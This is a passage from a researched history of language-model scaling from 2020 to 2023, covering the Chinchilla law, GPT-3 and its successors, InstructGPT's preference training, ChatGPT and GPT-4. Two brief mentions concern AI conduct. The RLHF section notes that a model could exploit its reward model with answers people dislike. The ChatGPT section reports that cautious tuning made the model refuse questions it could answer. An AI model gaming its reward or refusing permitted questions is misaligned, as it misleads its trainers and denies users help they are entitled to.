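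The published margins of error were also far too narrow. To justify them, DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and it probably had fewer than 500. A lead author of the DeepMind paper confirmed the cause. The fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers led it to stop too early. The new fit is:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

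The correction gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthened the rule. In 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* recovered the data again with a more exact method. It put the exponent for model size at about 0.50, with a margin of error more than forty times as wide as the one DeepMind had reported.

With the new constants, the formula attributes about 0.05 of Gopher's loss to its limited size and 0.13 to its limited text. For Chinchilla, each penalty is about 0.08. The predicted total loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is small, but closing it takes a lot of compute because returns to compute are so low. By the same formula, a model that balanced size and text well could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

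Later work supports roughly equal growth of parameters and text more firmly than it supports the specific ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) distorted the parameter counts in the DeepMind data in four ways. The main results held even with fairly large errors, though some systematic distortions made the best ratio change with scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer text collections, with no clear change as compute grows. Different ways of selecting the text made little difference in that study, which is some evidence against the idea that better text might explain the lower ratio.

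Experiments that all follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter can hardly separate the penalty for limited model size from the penalty for limited training text, because the two shrink together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that the scaling law's constants become very uncertain in this case. A laboratory therefore has to train some models at inefficient ratios to find out which ratio is best.

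The DeepMind team also noticed a slight bend in its data at high compute, which suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be smaller still. The rule minimises only the cost of training, not the cost of running the model, so a developer that expects heavy use has a reason to make its model smaller than the rule suggests.

### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

A developer cannot tell from a lower loss whether the model can add two numbers or pass an exam. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in ability.

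Models with similar losses can have very different benchmark scores. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by a little over 1 percent, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters had also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021, a group of 73 predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent a year later. Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022.

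*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On the tasks it collected, models did little better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. The smaller models' scores alone gave no reason to expect the improvement.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, will get about 3 percent of answers right. At 0.8 the score is 11 percent, and at 0.9 it is 35 percent, so equal gains in per-token accuracy produce larger and larger gains in the score. In the paper's arithmetic tests, giving partial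 credit for nearly correct answers made the improvement look much smoother.

A sharp rise in a score need not mean a sharp change inside the model. The rise still matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to the person who asked for it. Forecasters need to know whether they can predict from small models at what scale the rise will come. A measure that improves smoothly can help if they can convert it back into the score people care about, which is harder for tasks with many acceptable answers than for arithmetic.

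*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests such forecasts on tasks where the model writes out its answer, using models trained with less compute to predict the score of the one trained with the most. One method, based on the probability a model assigns to a reference solution, had very stable fitted constants. It predicted slightly better than the alternatives when the model had few attempts at each problem, but worse when it had many. Forecasts of ability are therefore possible for some tasks, but unlike forecasts of loss, they depend on the details of the test.

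### What predictability was worth to investors

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so choosing the wrong size can waste the whole budget. They used smaller trial runs to inform that choice. In their fixed-compute experiments, each run used at most about half a percent of Gopher's training compute. The full set of trials used far more, but a laboratory could reuse the results for later models.

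Scaling laws also let managers budget for improvements. GPT-3's final run cost an estimated $4.6 million. At the same price per operation, ten times the compute would cost $46 million and, according to OpenAI's scaling law, lower the loss by about 11 percent. A hundred times the compute would cost $460 million and lower it by 21 percent. No one could make such estimates for a research project, because the next good idea might come in a month or never. Sutskever drew this contrast when he told Patel that companies love scaling because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources".

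Developers who followed OpenAI's flawed split between model size and training data spent more than they needed to, but they still got better models. Gopher beat GPT-3 by 16 points on MMLU, although it was trained on even less text per parameter.

It is harder to show that scaling laws caused the spending. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI before the 2020 paper came out, and OpenAI's founders were already talking about needing billions a year. The laws could still have influenced later decisions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, says that many institutions began building large models both because scaling laws were predictable and because the models could be used in profitable products such as search engines. Its account and Sutskever's both come from people who built such models, and neither documents what investors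 had read before they invested.

The laws reduced only part of the risk. Investors could use them to estimate roughly how well a model would predict text, but not whether customers would pay for it or how soon a rival would offer the same thing. Spending ten times as much to lower the loss by 11 percent made sense only to someone who expected the lower loss to bring valuable new abilities, which the laws did not predict.

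The supply of text was another risk, and DeepMind's correction made it more pressing. Ten times the compute required less than twice as much text under OpenAI's split, but about 3.2 times as much under DeepMind's, which increased parameters and text in equal proportion. By DeepMind's estimates, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to repeated, paraphrased and machine-generated text, so that developers can estimate how much additional compute will improve their models once new text runs short.

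## GPT-3 and the laboratories that followed it, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, four months after its paper on scaling laws, OpenAI presented GPT-3. The model is the standard example of a scale-up, a project that enlarges a known recipe instead of looking for a new one. By August 2022, other developers had announced at least 13 language models with 100 billion parameters or more.

### What OpenAI kept and what it enlarged

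Brown and colleagues reused the design of GPT-2 for GPT-3, mainly changing some layers to compare each token only with nearby ones, which saves computation. The number of parameters grew 117-fold, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The training text grew much less, from 40 gigabytes to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop about GPT-3. OpenAI had recommended increasing parameters faster than training text, based on its scaling law.

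Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team kept the pages that most resembled good reference texts, removed near-duplicates and added books, Wikipedia and other selected sources. They trained the model on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but used less than half of the filtered web pages.

The team also tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model was by then too expensive, whereas a team whose best model took eight days on eight GPUs could have repeated the run. The researchers instead measured how the leftover questions affected the scores, found little effect on most tests, and marked or withheld the scores that might be inflated.

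OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters, each on the same amount of text. Loss continued to follow a power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, deviating only slightly, if at all.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The paper's main claim was that people could get the model to do a task by putting examples of it in the prompt. To translate a word, for example, a user types several English words with their French equivalents, then one more English word, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or zero-shot if the prompt contains only an instruction. The prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability.

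| Test (percent correct) | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze: choose the right ending | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| Natural Questions: detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

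GPT-3's TriviaQA result is impressive because the model had to answer from its parameters alone, while the earlier question-answering system in the table had trained on questions of the same kind and could search a collection of documents. GPT-3's result on the story test is less impressive, because GPT-1 had scored 86.5 percent on such a test after training on the task, with less than a thousandth of the parameters. The extra scale added little accuracy there, but it removed the need for a separate training run.

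Before GPT-3, some researchers had cited the LAMBADA benchmark as evidence against further scaling. Doubling the size of the record-holding model had gained only 1.5 points, and they concluded that making hardware and datasets many times larger was the wrong path. GPT-3 beat the record by 8 points without examples in its prompt and by 18 with them. However, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 also beat the 17-billion-parameter record holder when given examples, so part of the gain came from better prompting. Only larger models benefited from this, as the same prompts lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

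Accuracy at arithmetic depended much more sharply on model size. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8 percent of the time, and the full model 80 percent.

### What GPT-3 cost and who could use it

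The common estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3's final training run is probably too low. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a series of case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimates that the run cost $12 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $33 million. His estimate for all the computing, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, is $49 million, with an interval of $15 million to $130 million.

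By his central estimates, the final run took about a quarter of the computing budget, compared with under 5 percent for the English-to-Czech translation models of 2018. OpenAI still experimented, but it put a much larger share of its resources into one model.

In June 2020 OpenAI invited applications to use GPT-3 through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the continuation. Customers paid according to how much text they processed, and they could not download the model. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model that September. OpenAI kept a waiting list for the API until November 2021.

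Outsiders could test GPT-3 and build products on it through OpenAI's API, but they could not inspect its parameters or run it themselves. Rethink Priorities estimates that producing 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through the API, compared with $240 in computing for someone running BLOOM, a later model of about the same size.

### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the independent writer Gwern Branwen recalls them scoffing at the waste of training a model a hundred times larger for modest gains on benchmarks. Opinion shifted over the next six months, as people tried the API and the GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award. Branwen had sided with the enthusiasts from the start, so he is not a neutral witness. But according to the workshop summary, participants also found it remarkable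 that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen argued that once researchers had a network design that worked at any size, training larger versions on more varied data would produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. He had expected gains to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 showed no sign of this. GPT-3 was also cheap compared with large scientific or military projects, and he thought models with trillions of parameters might need budgets of only $10 million to $100 million.

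Branwen argued that learning to predict text should lead to intelligence. A model first learns letter frequencies, spelling and common phrases, which quickly lower its loss. The remaining errors involve harder problems, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story or knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer. These errors are rare, so correcting them barely changes the average loss. He estimated that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing at random, would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. By this reasoning, a tiny improvement in loss could reflect a large improvement in understanding, and a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to reason as well as they do.

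He overstates the progress when he writes in the essay that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. Even that comparison is inexact, because the two losses were measured on different texts.

Sceptics thought GPT-3 imitated reasoning without doing any. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2020 that it had learned how words relate to one another but not what they refer to, so nobody could trust what it wrote about the world. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted that larger models would be useful and that people would build wonderful things with them, but predicted that they would still not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would more readily produce text that sounded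 like abstract reasoning, but remain weak at the reasoning itself.

Branwen and the sceptics could both accept the scaling curves, but they disagreed about whether a model could keep lowering its loss without learning to reason. Loss is an average over billions of tokens, so it cannot show which side was right. Branwen conceded that the necessary data might not exist, or that models might go on absorbing facts and surface patterns indefinitely. The jump in arithmetic supported his view, since no model could memorise every sum, but GPT-3 struggled on the paper's natural-language inference tests, which involve judging whether one statement follows from another. Later models reason far better than GPT-3, but their developers also changed the training methods, so this improvement does not show that text prediction alone would have been enough.

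### The models that followed

The table leaves out mixture-of-experts models, because their parameter counts are not comparable with the others.

| Published | Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Could outsiders download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | China | 200 billion | No |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 billion | No |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 billion | No |
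| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 245 billion | No |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | US | 530 billion | No |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | UK | 280 billion | No |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | China | 260 billion | No |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | US | 137 billion | No |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | US | 540 billion | No |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | US | 175 billion | Researchers, on request |
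| June 2022 | YaLM | Yandex | Russia | 100 billion | Yes |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | International | 176 billion | Yes |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | China | 130 billion | On request |

Almost a year passed after GPT-3 before the first similar model appeared, and then more came quickly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* attributes the wave to economic, scientific and prestige motives. Companies could hope for profitable products and use a large model to advertise their competence, and a government could treat one as a matter of national pride. The paper infers from the pace of announcements that the economic and prestige motives were strong. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the paper does not examine any company's decision.

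Parameter counts were an easy source of prestige because anyone could compare them. DeepMind's Chinchilla soon showed that they were a poor guide to quality. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei apparently stopped training it long before it had learned as much as it could.

### How long it took to catch up

Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model avoids this problem by requiring at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. He measured two delays from GPT-3's publication. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months, in December 2020. Meta successfully replicated GPT-3 itself after 23 months, with OPT-175B. Rethink Priorities defines replication as training a model of the same design from scratch and coming within 2 percent of the original's performance on the same benchmarks.

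DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021, so for a year OpenAI's lead looked much longer to outsiders than it was. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner and OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

The 23 months are also weak evidence of how hard replication was, because few groups attempted it. Most developers wanted something they could present as new, such as a larger model or one for Chinese or Korean. Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3, by volunteers at EleutherAI.

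For most laboratories that followed GPT-3, computing was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost only about $660,000. Expertise was the next obstacle, though money could partly replace it. With $10 million for computing, a developer could afford failed runs and would need only about four people with a combined two years' full-time experience of training large models. With $2 million, almost everything had to work, and he thought only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and equipment for that.

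Google and DeepMind already had the machines, engineers and data. In Cottier's judgement, they did not appreciate how useful such a model would be or how reliably scaling would improve it. The GPT-3 paper showed both to anyone who read it. Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener making a similar point about the atomic bomb, that the most valuable secret was that it could be built.

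Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to the laboratories that followed, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. Developers also published details of datasets, smaller models and ways of splitting a model across many chips, which made the next model easier to build even when they kept their own model's parameters secret.

Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost an estimated $1.7 million, about a seventh of the cost of OpenAI's run for GPT-3. Most of the saving probably came from newer GPUs, which could be up to six times as efficient. Cottier thinks that if nobody had published GPT-3 or the scaling laws, another developer would have reached one or the other in about six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. If his central estimate is right, publication sped up the followers by less than a year.

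### EleutherAI and BigScience

EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted a model like GPT-3 that anyone could download. They had free use of some of Google's AI chips, but not enough to train a model that large. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, then provided GPUs for free. The group released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022.

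GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The project was held back by a lack of GPUs, because CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skill to train a model of GPT-3's size. Nobody found out whether it did, because training at that scale brings problems that smaller runs do not reveal.

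BigScience was a public research project that brought together academics, volunteers and staff of the company Hugging Face. It first produced T0, with 11 billion parameters, and then trained BLOOM, with 176 billion, on a supercomputer partly funded by the French government. BLOOM matched GPT-3's size 26 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Training large models had meanwhile been moving from universities to companies, and even BLOOM depended on Hugging Face's engineers.

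Developers again found it easier to match GPT-3's size than its performance. In November 2022, Cottier was 90 percent confident that no model available for immediate download was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

### Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic

Knowledge of scaling also spread when people changed employers, a route Cottier's case studies don't cover. In a friendly announcement in December 2020, OpenAI said that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with several colleagues. OpenAI credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and said the group planned to start a new project that would probably do more research and less product development.

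The group founded Anthropic, an AI safety and research company, and announced it in May 2021 with $124 million in funding. Amodei has since said in interviews that the founders were convinced both that models would keep improving with more compute and that scaling needed safety work alongside it. He has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says it was more productive to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's.

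These explanations are compatible, but both come from parties with a reputation to protect. Author lists are firmer evidence of what OpenAI lost. Two years after the GPT-3 paper, eight of the 31 people who wrote it were at Anthropic and co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They include Tom Brown and Ben Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two on the scaling laws paper. Anthropic therefore had first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI had built GPT-3.

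### Was it already a race?

The record from 2020 to 2022 looks mostly like imitation rather than a race, at least until the last months of 2022. Developers in a race move faster or take less care because they expect their rivals to do so, while developers who imitate only need to have seen something worth copying.

The laboratories that followed OpenAI did not rush to outspend it. If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, Gopher used about 1.6 times as much as GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG about 2.7 times as much, and PaLM, which was trained on 780 billion tokens, about 8 times as much. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year on average since 2020, a rate that would have given a factor of about 22 by the time PaLM appeared. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend for its date, which explains some of the gap, but a developer determined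 to overtake it could have afforded more compute.

Branwen had predicted this restraint. He thought Google Brain was too practical to take such a gamble, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence through a separate invention for each ability. In October 2020 he noted that nobody else had passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which came out before GPT-3. The long publication delays also suggest that laboratories were not racing for recognition, though a laboratory can delay a paper while training its next model as fast as it can.

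By May 2022, however, competition was affecting developers' decisions. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an organisational push towards larger language models, although work on Gopher's predecessors had already begun. People at OpenAI also seem to have worried that someone else would build a model like GPT-3 first. By May 2022, Branwen was describing scaling as a priority at both DeepMind and Google Brain. There is little evidence, though, that competition was leading developers to cut back on testing or caution.

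The large companies were still reluctant to release their models to the public. In 2022 Branwen expected fear of bad publicity to keep them reluctant and leave the striking applications to startups. He has since called this his most important wrong prediction, because it failed within months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

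## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the turn from papers to products

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The launch therefore did not depend on a new increase in scale. Since GPT-3, OpenAI had learned to train models on people's judgements of their answers, and it now made the result available to anyone with a web browser.

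### Training on human preferences

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so the model often continued an instruction instead of following it. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story assignments of the same kind, while a version tuned on human feedback wrote the story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI made the tuned version, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts, some their own and others from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

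Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score, r. The scores have to fit this formula as well as possible:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

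If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers A. A three-point lead raises the chance to 95 percent. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare, so contractors produced a lot of training data per hour.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. InstructGPT wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted InstructGPT's parameters to raise this quantity:

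r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, and p_old is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives to the same answer. The second term penalizes drifting away from that earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model only approximates what people like, so without the penalty the training could find answers that score well but that people would dislike. The tuned models had also become worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and OpenAI reversed most of this decline by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training.

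The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

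The people who judged the models had also supplied the training data, which could have biased the result, but a separate group of contractors who had supplied none of it showed much the same preferences. The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since they came from customers already using early versions of it, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Both groups' judgements were noisy, however. Any two contractors who had supplied training data agreed only about 73 percent of the time.

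People can also prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later found that human feedback made no difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. The abilities came mostly from pre-training, and tuning made them easier to use. Ease of use can matter more to a customer than extra size, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of tuning was more cost-effective than training larger models.

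### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT but added conversations. Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form.

ChatGPT's launch post listed known faults. The model sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and training it to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. It was also wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

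More than a million people had tried ChatGPT by 5 December 2022, according to Carpenter's *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (2022). MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that, by some estimates, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever.

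When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, neither its base model nor its tuning method was new, and OpenAI's customers already had access to InstructGPT. ChatGPT added a free conversational interface where users could ask follow-up questions without learning how to write prompts. We cannot tell from its growth how much each of these features mattered. The InstructGPT experiment at least rules out size as the whole explanation, because a far larger model without the tuning had been available for two years and never attracted as many users.

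### What Google and Anthropic had kept back

Google had described a comparable chatbot ten months earlier. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) presents a 137-billion-parameter model trained on public dialogues and web pages. The model generated several possible replies, removed those it classified as unsafe, checked claims against outside sources and ranked the remaining replies. To teach it these judgements, Google paid workers to hold 6,400 conversations with it and others to rate its replies.

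Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did much less for safety or "groundedness", the share of its factual claims that authoritative sources support. Tuning on the workers' ratings improved both, though LaMDA still did worse than people.

From August 2022, Google let the public try LaMDA in an app, but only in a few structured scenarios. At a staff meeting shortly after ChatGPT appeared, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean answered that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Dean said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", a remark Entrepreneur also reported. Both articles rely on CNBC's account of the meeting.

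The two executives were speaking to worried staff after a rival's success, so they had a reason to present the delay as prudence. But Google's researchers had documented the same weaknesses in January, so the concern predated ChatGPT.

Anthropic had also built a chatbot, Claude. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and for the same reason it generally did not publish its capabilities research. The company began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

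This explanation, published in March 2023, is Anthropic's own account of its motives. If the account is right, Anthropic's caution depended on what others did. A company that holds a model back only while it is well ahead of publicly available models loses its reason to wait once a rival releases something similar.

### November 2022 to April 2023

Many histories treat everything in the following months as a reaction to ChatGPT. The evidence for that differs from case to case.

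| Date | Event | Evidence that ChatGPT caused it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google declares a "code red" | Direct, from press reports |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI | Weak for the deal itself |
| 6 February | Google announces its chatbot Bard | Strong |
| 7 February | Microsoft presents a chatbot for its search engine, Bing | Mixed |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Weak, since preparations began in August 2022 |
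| 14 March | Anthropic releases Claude | Indirect, through its release policy |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to users in the US and UK | Strong |
| 20 April | Google announces the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind | Circumstantial |

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best documented. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* quotes a New York Times report that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups inside the company" to meet the threat. Google moved staff from several departments to new AI prototypes and products, aiming for a conference in May. This effort produced Bard, which first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

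Google's public attitude to errors changed too. In December, Dean had said that rival chatbots would "make stuff up", and Google had given this as a reason for waiting. By April it had released Bard, and when an interviewer asked Pichai whether Bard was producing many such hallucinations, he said that it was and that this was "expected", because nobody in the field had solved the problem (quoted in Murray, 2023).

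Microsoft's case is less clear. Its deal with OpenAI was worth $10 billion, according to MIT Technology Review, ten times what it had invested in 2019. But in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Wall Street Journal had already reported advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's success may have affected the size or timing of the deal. Bing's chatbot also drew on work that predated ChatGPT, because it ran on GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March 2023.

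OpenAI had been working on GPT-4 and its release plan since early August 2022, so GPT-4 cannot have begun as a response to ChatGPT's popularity. There is no clear evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic chose 14 March because of the other.

The merger ended a costly duplication of work on large language models between Google Brain, which had trained LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind, which had trained Gopher and Chinchilla. Pichai said that combining their staff and computing resources would speed up progress, and the new Google DeepMind was soon building the Gemini models. ChatGPT probably made the merger more urgent, but Google did not give it as the reason in its announcement, and the rising cost of training would have strengthened the case for pooling computers anyway.

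### What OpenAI stopped publishing

GPT-4 was a clear improvement on GPT-3.5. It scored in about the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10 percent. GPT-4 also scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla had scored 67.6 percent. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" did not give the model's size.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
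|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes of web pages linked from Reddit | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each source | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Training compute | Not given | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | Withheld |
| Hardware | Not given | Type of GPU | Withheld |
| Could outsiders download the model? | Yes, in stages during 2019 | No | No |

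OpenAI became more secretive over these years, but not steadily. It disclosed more about how it trained GPT-3 than it had about GPT-2, but stopped releasing the model itself. With GPT-4, it withheld both the model and the details of how it was trained.

The GPT-4 Technical Report gives two reasons for withholding the model's design and size, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 over safety worries but still published its design and size. Competition was therefore the newer publicly stated reason, and by March 2023 OpenAI had a popular product to protect. The two motives are hard to separate from outside, since concealing a method slows rivals whatever the purpose. Anthropic was withholding its capabilities research on safety grounds before it had released a chatbot.

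Google had made the opposite choice with LaMDA, publishing how it built the chatbot but not releasing it to the public. The LaMDA paper gives the number of chips (1,024), the training time (57.7 days) and the share of the chips' peak speed that Google achieved (56.5 percent). If the paper's figure of 123 trillion operations per second is the peak speed of one chip, the training took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train on about 430 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the text Google had collected. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4 without relying on leaks or guesses.

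The secrecy also makes some of the report's scientific claims hard to check. OpenAI says that it predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, using a scaling law fitted to models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The formula was

L = a × Cᵇ + c

where C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Kaplan and colleagues had published their constants in 2020. The GPT-4 report omits a, b and c, and its graph measures compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

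OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its results on a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This was useful evidence that a laboratory could forecast some abilities in addition to loss, though other developers could not copy the method from the report.

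Outsiders could also no longer tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of 5,214 prompts. Both models had been trained on human preferences, so such training alone does not explain the gap. More compute, better training text or a better design could each explain part of it.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, judges the GPT-4 report more favorably, crediting it with setting a precedent for presenting benchmark results, safety information and limitations together. That credit is partly deserved. The report describes risks that outside experts had looked for and explains in some detail how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. In one step, a copy of GPT-4 graded answers against a written rubric, and the training rewarded proper refusals as well as helpful answers to harmless questions.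 This gave users more information about the model's behavior, though researchers learned less about how to build it.

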